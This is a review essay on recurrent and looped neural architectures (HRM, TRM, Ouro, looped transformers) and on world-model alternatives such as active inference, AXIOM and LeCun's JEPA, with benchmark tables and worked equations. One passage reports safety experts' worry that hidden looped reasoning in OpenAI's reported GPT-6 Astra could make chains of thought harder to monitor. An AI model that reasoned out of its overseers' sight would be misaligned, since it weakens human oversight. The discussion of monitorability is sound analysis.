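The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore laboratory Sapient published in June 2025, got high scores on hard puzzles with only 27 million parameters. Chaubard, who thinks general intelligence requires recurrence during training, lists it first among the candidates in *(Train Time) Recurrence as a necessary condition for General Intelligence*. It has two small networks, one that updates often and one that updates rarely, an arrangement that Sapient compares to fast and slow rhythms in the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, sets out the procedure:

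1. Turn the puzzle into a list of numbers x, and keep two states, one fast and one slow.
2. Update the fast state twice, using x and both states, then update the slow state once, using both states.
3. Repeat step 2.
4. Read an answer from the slow state, compare it with the right answer and adjust the weights.
5. Carry both states into another round from step 2, for up to 16 rounds.

In step 4, HRM uses the one-step gradient, which takes little compute. That would be reasonable near a fixed point, but HRM takes only six updates per round, and Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that its states are still changing after those updates.

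Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) drops both the biological justification and the fixed-point assumption. It treats the slow state as the current answer, y, and the fast state as a scratchpad, z. A single two-layer network updates z six times from the puzzle, y and z, then updates y once from y and z. It runs this cycle three times per round, and the gradient passes through all seven updates of the last cycle. Extending the gradient to all seven updates alone raised accuracy on difficult Sudoku puzzles from 56.5% to 87.4%. Replacing the updates with a true fixed-point solver slowed training and worsened the results.

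| Model | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that answers directly | 27M | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27M | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7M | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5M or 19M | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

The Sudoku and maze sets have only 1,000 training puzzles each, plus altered copies of the Sudoku puzzles and rotated or reflected copies of the mazes. A network with more layers and fewer repetitions reached only 79.5% on Sudoku at a similar total depth, and Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit so few examples. The best version for Sudoku solved none of the mazes (last row), so success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another.

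### What mattered in the solvers

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested which parts of HRM produced its score. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then varied one part at a time, using the public puzzles:

- **The two-speed design.** An ordinary transformer of the same size, put in HRM's place, came within about 5 percentage points without any tuning, and it used less computation.
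- **The outer rounds.** Going from one round to two added 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the one-round score.
- **When the rounds happen.** A model trained with up to 16 rounds but run with only one did over 15 points better than a model trained with one.
- **Other puzzles.** Training only on the example pairs of the puzzles in the test lowered the score from 41% to 31%.

So the benefit came mostly from training the network to correct its own answers. Because the network keeps much of that benefit when it runs only one round, it is poor evidence that intelligence needs ongoing dynamics. TRM's Sudoku results are better evidence for recurrence, because accuracy rose from 63.2% to 87.4% as the depth of each round grew from 7 layers to 42. Sudoku requires long chains of deductions, each depending on the last, that a short computation can't finish.

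HRM also depends heavily on training on the test puzzles' own example pairs. When it solves a grid, it receives only the grid and an ID number for the puzzle in that particular rotation and colouring, not the example pairs. It uses the ID to look up a list of learned numbers, so it can't be used on a puzzle whose ID was not in its training set. ARC Prize describes this as using gradient descent to write a small program for each puzzle into the weights.

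A plain transformer can do about as well as TRM on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an eight-layer transformer that Mithil Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It scored 44% on those puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Removing either its two-dimensional position encoding or the numbers it learned for each puzzle reduced the ARC-AGI-1 score to 24%. Hu and colleagues' image network, which also has no special recurrence, scored higher than Vakde's transformer.

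Vakde concludes that researchers gave recursion too much credit. He also objects to calling TRM a 7-million-parameter model, because its table of puzzle identities has more than 100 million parameters. With 960 puzzles, 1,000 altered copies of each and 512 numbers per copy, such a table would hold nearly 500 million. His result is strong evidence that ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require recursion over a hidden state. But his transformer still uses a loop, since it generates the grid one token at a time and takes earlier tokens as input, and he did not test it on Sudoku, where recursion helped most.

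ARC Prize still gave TRM its first prize for papers in 2025, and researchers have kept simplifying the design. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists several successors, including one that needs only one state. All the solvers are tiny and learn one kind of puzzle at a time, and TRM gives only one answer even when several are possible. No frontier model is known to use any of these solvers.

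### Looped language models

Looped language models repeat some of a transformer's layers before producing each token. This preserves parallel training, because all the positions in a passage can go through the first loop together, then the second. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. It has only eight layers:

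1. Two opening layers turn the text into lists of numbers, e.
2. Four middle layers compute new s = R(e, s), starting from a random state s, and repeat this r times.
3. Two closing layers turn the final s into probabilities for the next token.

With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of loops varied at random during training, so a user can choose it when running the model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 42% with 32 loops and 0% with one. On an easier sentence-completion test, eight loops were nearly enough.

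Two earlier training runs failed. In one, looping made the states of all the tokens almost identical. In the other, the network learned to ignore its incoming state, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. Training a recurrent network by gradient descent evidently doesn't guarantee that it will use its recurrence.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Training began with eight loops but was unstable, so the researchers cut the number to four. After each loop, a small gate estimates the probability that the model should stop. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 after the first three loops, the total probability of having stopped rises from 0.1 to 0.55 to 0.91, so with a threshold of 0.9, the model would stop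 after the third loop.

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.4 | 62.5 | 73.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 71.0 | 53.5 | 71.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.9 | 70.3 | 72.9 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 25.8 | 59.6 |

Ouro outperformed a model almost three times its size in mathematics, but the two had different training data, and Ouro's last training stages included many worked solutions. Zhu and colleagues' controlled experiments are more informative. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped ones were better at combining facts. Geiping and colleagues' model showed the same pattern, improving by 11 points on a science test when the prompt included a relevant fact.

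### Equal parameters and equal computation

Running the same layers four times takes about as much computation as running four different sets once. Ouro's larger model therefore needs roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. Geiping and colleagues compared their looped model with a twin that had the same parameters but went through the middle layers only once. After 180 billion tokens of training each, the looped model scored about 10% on GSM8K and the twin about 2%. But the looped model used 132 layers per token and the twin used eight, so the comparison shows that extra computation helps but doesn't establish that looping is the best way to use it.

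Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, kept the computation equal. They trained 116 models that each applied 20 layers per token, with between one and eight loops, and fitted a scaling law in which a looped model counts as having

N_once + r^0.46 × N_loop

parameters, where N_once is the number outside the loop, N_loop the number inside it and r the number of loops. An exponent of 1 would mean that repeating a block is as good as adding new ones, and an exponent of 0 would mean that repetition adds nothing. With four loops, r^0.46 is about 1.9, so the block counts as nearly two blocks but costs as much as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion. The disadvantage remained in a test with about 20 times as much computation as their largest fitted runs.

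The exponent depends on the design, though. It fell to 0.38 when training passed gradients through only the last few loops, as Geiping and colleagues did, and rose to 0.65 with extra parallel channels between loops. These results are for general text prediction. Schwethelm and colleagues also cite earlier comparisons at equal computation, in which looped models were worse at recalling facts but did as well or better on reasoning tests.

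Looping does better when designers can restore the missing parameters without adding much computation. A mixture-of-experts model allows this because it stores many alternative blocks, which lets it hold more knowledge, but uses only a few for each token. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a looped mixture-of-experts model scaled better than an ordinary dense transformer but worse than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. According to Raschka, a September 2026 paper called SMELT found, by contrast, that looped mixture-of-experts models did better than ordinary ones. SMELT's designers ran the middle half of the layers twice, made the layers narrower to offset the extra computation, and added experts to keep the parameter count equal. In experiments with up to 54 billion parameters, they estimated that their models needed 6.8% to 18% less training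 computation to reach the same loss.

The length of training also matters. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports that two-loop models needed less computation than ordinary ones to reach the same loss when both trained on far more text than would be optimal for their size. Developers often train this way because a small model takes less computation to run. Looping may therefore suit commercial models better than Schwethelm and colleagues' results suggest, though only with a few loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, and its developers found that a third pass added too little to justify the extra computation.

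Each extra loop also makes users wait longer. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that standard software stores separate keys and values for every loop, so memory use grows with the number of loops. Chains of thought have drawbacks too, but they work with existing software. Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Ouro without success, partly because the fast text-generation programs they used are built for a fixed number of steps per token. Since reinforcement learning produced much of the recent progress in reasoning, such practical obstacles can matter more than a small improvement in loss.

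The hidden-space thinking of looped models also resembles the processing in ordinary feedforward models. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that the layers within each loop go through much the same stages. In many models, each layer in the loop settles to its own fixed point, so the activity repeats the same cycle. More loops add little after that, which fits the finding in *Parcae* (2026) that the benefit of extra loops at the time of use levels off predictably.

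### Reported looping in GPT-6 Astra

Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. If the report is right, it is the first sign of any of these architectures in a leading American model. OpenAI has not confirmed the report, though Raschka thinks it highly likely to be true. The best evidence from OpenAI is a statement by its chief scientist, Pachocki, that the depth of computation in Astra is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which would fit either looping the layers twice or adding more ordinary layers.

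In either case, Astra's computation for each token would have a fixed depth, so the limit on a single pass would still apply. A model could avoid that limit only by looping more times on larger problems.

The report also caused alarm, because developers read chains of thought to check what a model is doing, and a model that reasons in hidden loops could leave them less to read. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, writes that experts fear a step toward opaque reasoning. According to Astra's safety documentation, its written reasoning was somewhat harder to monitor than its predecessor's, mostly because it was shorter. Raschka replies that more capable models tend to need fewer words, so the shorter text doesn't show that looping is responsible.

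A more radical design passes more information from one token to the next. The full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026, which Raschka also describes, feeds the network's whole final state at one token into its computation for the next, along with the chosen word. In tests on a model with a billion parameters, it shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without reducing accuracy, but the shortening disappeared once the model had been trained to follow instructions. This feedback is much closer to what the dynamical critics want than repeating layers within a token. However, the computation for each token can't begin until the previous token's is finished, a dependency that transformers avoided in training.

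Raschka attributes most of Astra's strength to better data and training methods, whether or not it loops. The published measurements are consistent with this. A saving of 6.8% to 18% in computation is worth having on a very expensive training run, but it is far smaller than the twelvefold efficiency gain that Patel and Han attributed to better data.

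## Active inference and world models as alternatives

Two other research programmes change what the system is for, whereas recurrent and looped networks change how it computes its answer. They are active inference, which comes from neuroscience, and joint-embedding prediction, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun has promoted since 2022. In both, the system learns to predict what will happen in an environment, including the effects of its own actions, and uses the predictions to decide what to do. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) traces this idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small model of outside reality in their heads and try out possible actions there first.

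### Variational free energy

Active inference grew out of the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston introduced about twenty years ago as a theory of the brain. An active-inference agent has a model of how hidden states of the world, x, produce its observations, o. It also has a belief q(x), which gives each state a probability. The variational free energy of that belief is

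F = Σₓ q(x) × [ln q(x) − ln p(x, o)]

where p(x, o) is the probability that the model gives to the state and the observation together. *Sensorimotor Visual Perception on Embodied System Using Free Energy Principle* (2020) also writes it in two parts:

F = KL[q(x) ‖ p(x|o)] − ln p(o)

The first part measures how far the agent's belief is from the belief that its model and the observation justify. It is zero when the two beliefs match and positive otherwise. The second part is the surprise, which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability.

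Perception lowers F by changing the belief, which shrinks the first part. Action can lower F by changing the world so that the next observation is less surprising. This produces useful behaviour only if the agent's model treats preferred observations as likely. For example, an animal that needs warmth expects to be warm, and moves until it is.

Since the agent hasn't yet made its next observation, it compares actions by their expected free energy:

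G = expected value of −ln p̂(o) − expected information gain

Here p̂(o) is high for observations the agent prefers, and the information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from the next observation. The agent picks the action with the lowest G. In the standard account, *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), the agent can also value information about the workings of its own model, known in the theory as novelty.

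### A robot in the shade

Suppose a solar-powered robot is in either sun or shade. Its light sensor reads "bright" 90% of the time in the sun and 20% of the time in the shade. The robot starts with a 50% belief in each state, and the sensor then reads "dim".

The model gives "sun and dim" a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and "shade and dim" 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the robot kept its old belief, its free energy would be

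0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.40) = 1.26

Updating the belief to 11% sun and 89% shade lowers F to 0.80. That equals the surprise, −ln 0.45, so no other belief could give a lower F.

The robot can now stay where it is or cross to the other side, from shade to sun or from sun to shade. Its preference distribution p̂ assigns 0.9 to bright readings and 0.1 to dim ones. The penalty for a reading, −ln p̂, is therefore 0.11 for bright and 2.30 for dim.

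| Action | Chance of sun afterwards | Chance of a bright reading | Expected cost | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 11% | 28% | 1.69 | 0.11 | 1.58 |
| Cross | 89% | 82% | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

The robot crosses, mainly because it expects a bright reading there. If it had no preference between readings, the preference term would be 0.69 for both actions, and the choice would depend on information gain. The robot would still cross, by a small margin, because its sensor makes fewer mistakes in the sun.

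### Curiosity in a learned model

Engineers often add a curiosity bonus to a reward-seeking agent and must choose its weight. Expected free energy has curiosity built in, but engineers still have to choose how much it counts. Nuijten and de Vries (2026) point out in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* that strengthening the preferences has the same effect as reducing the bonus.

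Most earlier agents of this kind explored only with models whose structure a designer had supplied. Nuijten and de Vries's agent learned its model from scratch, but they told it which observations earn a reward. They tested it on four simulated control problems in which the reward is the same everywhere except near the goal. Each run lasted ten episodes, or 3,000 to 5,000 steps. The table gives the average share of the tenth episode that each agent spent at the goal. PETS is an established planner that also learns a world model, and here it has a curiosity bonus tuned separately for each problem.

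| Problem | Full agent | Same agent without information gain | PETS with tuned bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a pendulum upright | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Swing a two-part arm above a line | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

Without information gain, the agent did worse than random actions on three problems. The goal lay beyond its planning range, so every plan looked equally good and the agent stayed near its starting point. In the cart-and-pole problem, random movements often swing the pole upright by chance, so the agent found the goal without information gain.

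The last layer of Nuijten and de Vries's agent's model fits a linear relation to features that a neural network has learned, which makes that layer a kernel machine. The agent judges its uncertainty by checking whether an action's features point in directions that its data already cover, and uses this to decide where to go next. Guo and colleagues' rank gap uses a similar idea to predict where a network will fail. A system that interpolates is less limited if it can detect where its data are thin and collect more, though this doesn't help when it has only one attempt.

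When Nuijten and de Vries put walls close to the cart, neither their agent nor any of the others succeeded in six runs. Their agent's model is smooth, so it can't represent a sudden collision. Collisions made up 18% of the data but caused 62% of the error in the cart's predicted speed. One would expect this kind of failure from Chollet's argument about smooth functions.

### AXIOM

AXIOM, which the company VERSES published in 2025, handles collisions by switching between simple rules. Its world model has no neural network and doesn't learn by gradient descent. *AXIOM* (2025) describes four parts:

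1. The first groups the pixels of each frame into objects.
2. The second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape.
3. The third keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, that any object can use.
4. The fourth learns when an object changes its motion and when the player scores, based on the nearest object and the player's action.

Each part stores what it has learned as clusters and adds a new cluster when an observation fits none of the existing ones. Every 500 frames, AXIOM merges clusters in the fourth part if doing so doesn't make its predictions worse. For example, it can merge several penalties into the rule that the player loses points wherever a ball hits the bottom of the screen. To choose an action, it simulates up to 512 plans, each 32 steps long, and compares their expected free energy.

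VERSES designed ten simple arcade games and used them to compare AXIOM with BBF, which learns without a world model, and DreamerV3, which learns one with neural networks. The tests allowed 10,000 steps per game, and the scores are total rewards averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
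| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM won by a wide margin on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. Its leads on Bounce and Impact were within the variation between runs. It trailed both rivals on Cross and Drive, although the paper's text describes it as at least on par on every game. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million. On the games where the rivals seemed to have learned nothing in 10,000 steps, they improved with more training.

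Active inference itself seems to explain little of this success. In eight of the ten games, AXIOM's average score was higher without the information gain, which sometimes drew it toward informative situations that lost it points. Most of the benefit came from knowledge about objects that, as *AXIOM* acknowledges, its designers had built in. The paper proposes learning this knowledge from data as the next step.

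There is little independent evidence. A press release from Verses AI (2025) called AXIOM "up to 60 per cent better" than DreamerV3 and said a third party had validated the result. VERSES's *Active Inference Research* lists the validation report, by Soothsayer, but a check of VERSES's own benchmark can't show how AXIOM performs on games chosen by others. According to Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Status update summary*, the company has been applying its technology to ARC-AGI-3 while giving priority to financial services. The company's research list includes no ARC-AGI-3 score, though it does include a paper on household robots that uses active inference on Meta's Habitat benchmark.

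### LeCun's case against predicting tokens

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that a system should be called an agent if it can't predict the consequences of its actions. He thinks predicting text is a poor way to learn this, partly because text carries less information than vision. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much data as the training text of the largest language models. Children born blind learn to speak fluently, so language doesn't depend on all this visual data, but physical skills may depend on it more.

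LeCun also argues that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. But the long proofs of 2026 show that these models can recover from mistakes, and world models have the same problem. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) warns that errors can build up over imagined steps, so a plan that succeeds in the model may fail in the real world.

His strongest argument concerns video. Nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a model that has to generate every pixel of the next frame wastes effort on trying. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a summary of the next frame instead. An encoder E turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a predictor P learns to minimise

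‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where x is the current frame, a is the action and y is the next frame. The encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the position of the tree.

This objective has a trivial solution. If the encoder gives the same numbers for every frame, the prediction is always perfect even though the system has learned nothing. Designers therefore have to prevent this collapse, for example by adding a second term to the objective that keeps the representations spread out.

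A trained JEPA chooses actions by search:

1. Encode the current camera image and an image of the goal.
2. Propose many sequences of actions and predict where each one leads.
3. Keep the sequences that end closest to the goal, and try variations on them.
4. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, then take a new image and start again.

### V-JEPA 2 and AMI Labs

Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the largest test of the idea on robots. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, it first learned from more than a million hours of internet video. It then learned what an arm's movements do from fewer than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that it could control robot arms in new places without further training if researchers supplied images of the intermediate goals. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% for picking up and moving unfamiliar objects. Planning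 each movement took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a model that generated video.

The speed supports LeCun's choice to predict summaries. The results are weaker evidence that JEPA learns as efficiently as a child, because V-JEPA 2 was trained on video lasting more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and people still had to divide longer tasks into stages for it.

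LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. He and his collaborators have since presented LeWorldModel, a JEPA with about 15 million parameters that learns directly from pixels. French Tech Journal reports that LeWorldModel plans 48 times as fast as alternatives built on much larger pretrained models. Preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the choice of prediction target but also showed that current models are brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

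In September, Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026). FutureSearch's median forecast for a first public release is March 2028, and FutureSearch gives a 21% chance that a world model will beat leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028.

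### Whether free energy explains too much

Critics of the free energy principle object that it can fit any behaviour. Suppose the robot had stayed in the shade. An observer could say that it prefers dim readings and set p̂ to 0.9 for dim. Staying would then have a G of 0.61 and crossing 1.79, so staying would be the correct choice. A theorist who can choose the preferences after seeing the behaviour can explain any behaviour without having predicted it. The principle is open to this objection partly because of how it is worded. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) states it as a claim that systems which maintain themselves can, under suitable assumptions, be described "as if" they minimise free energy.

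Defenders can reply that the predictions come from particular models, which a researcher must specify in advance. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) goes further and develops active inference without the free energy principle. Nuijten and de Vries's experiment could easily have contradicted them, because the agent might have performed just as well without its information gain.

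This reply defends the agents but makes the principle much less appealing. If the principle is compatible with any behaviour, it gives no reason to expect agents based on it to outperform others, so engineers have to judge them by their results. De Vries concedes that the engineering case "remains largely unvalidated". These agents also don't build or repair themselves, so, like language models, they clearly fall short of autopoiesis.

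### Gradient descent again

A JEPA learns by gradient descent, so Domingos's formula applies to its encoder and predictor as much as to a language model. LeCun's supporters could answer that the system's actions come from a search, which the formula doesn't describe. The search can combine familiar predictions into a plan that isn't in the training data. But a language-model agent that tries several approaches and tests them also searches, so the same argument applies to it. The search also doesn't help when the predictions are wrong, as the cart's were near a wall.

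AXIOM avoids the theorem but still relies on similarity, since it assigns each new observation to the best-fitting cluster. Its advantage is that some clusters contain rules. Once it has identified a straight-line motion, for example, it can extend that line beyond the places where it has observed an object moving.

### World models inside language models

LeCun's argument would be much weaker if language models already built world models to predict text. Kenneth Li and colleagues found evidence of this in 2022. They trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position.

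In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. 蒋 reports that it gave sensible routes between two places but did badly when it had to make a detour. The map the researchers reconstructed from its answers contained streets that don't exist, so the model had learned to continue ordinary journeys without learning a consistent map. Predicting well therefore doesn't prove that a model has understood its environment, and the Othello result shows only that training can produce such understanding in a small, closed world.

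Newer agents can also write a world model as a program. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a harness in which language models write each game's rules as code, check the code against everything observed so far and use it to plan. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games in this harness and 13% in the official one.

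The skill is uneven, however. *GameReplica* (2026) asked agents to explore 25 web games, each at five levels of difficulty, and then program working copies. Across six models, the copies reproduced the look of the games better than their rules. Most of the identified failures of weaker models began during exploration. These models struggled to choose informative actions, the problem that expected free energy addresses.

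### Results on the same games

*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) tested WARC-Agent, an agent built around a learned world model, on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. The agent cleared the first level in 46% of runs, compared with 34% for a version whose world model stayed frozen during play. In the runs where both succeeded, the learning version needed a median of 60 actions and the frozen one 293. This is good evidence that updating a world model during play helps.

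Language-model agents are far ahead on the same games. *Tycho* (2026) lists 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Sol from November. The model solved all 25 games in 11 of them and 24 in the other. Three of the runs used no separate world model and averaged 7,047 actions and $26 each. The most expensive design, which had the model build a program of each game as a separate world model, averaged 6,516 actions and $164, or about 8% fewer actions at six times the cost. GPT-6 Astra also achieved a near-perfect score in September without a purpose-built world model.

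The gap is evidence against the claim that an agent needs a dedicated world model to discover unfamiliar rules and plan with them. It doesn't prove that language models have the better architecture, because they had far more training before playing the games.

The alternatives have a better case in robotics. De Vries thinks a team of toddlers would probably beat the world-champion humanoid robots at football, and success with text and turn-based games has not closed that gap. A player has to act within a fraction of a second on incomplete information, whereas a language model can take minutes to choose a move in a puzzle. De Vries's proposed design suits football because it updates its beliefs continuously and can act on them at any moment. So far, researchers have demonstrated these advantages only in small experiments. They have tried V-JEPA 2 on real robots, but at 16 seconds per movement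 it is much too slow for football.
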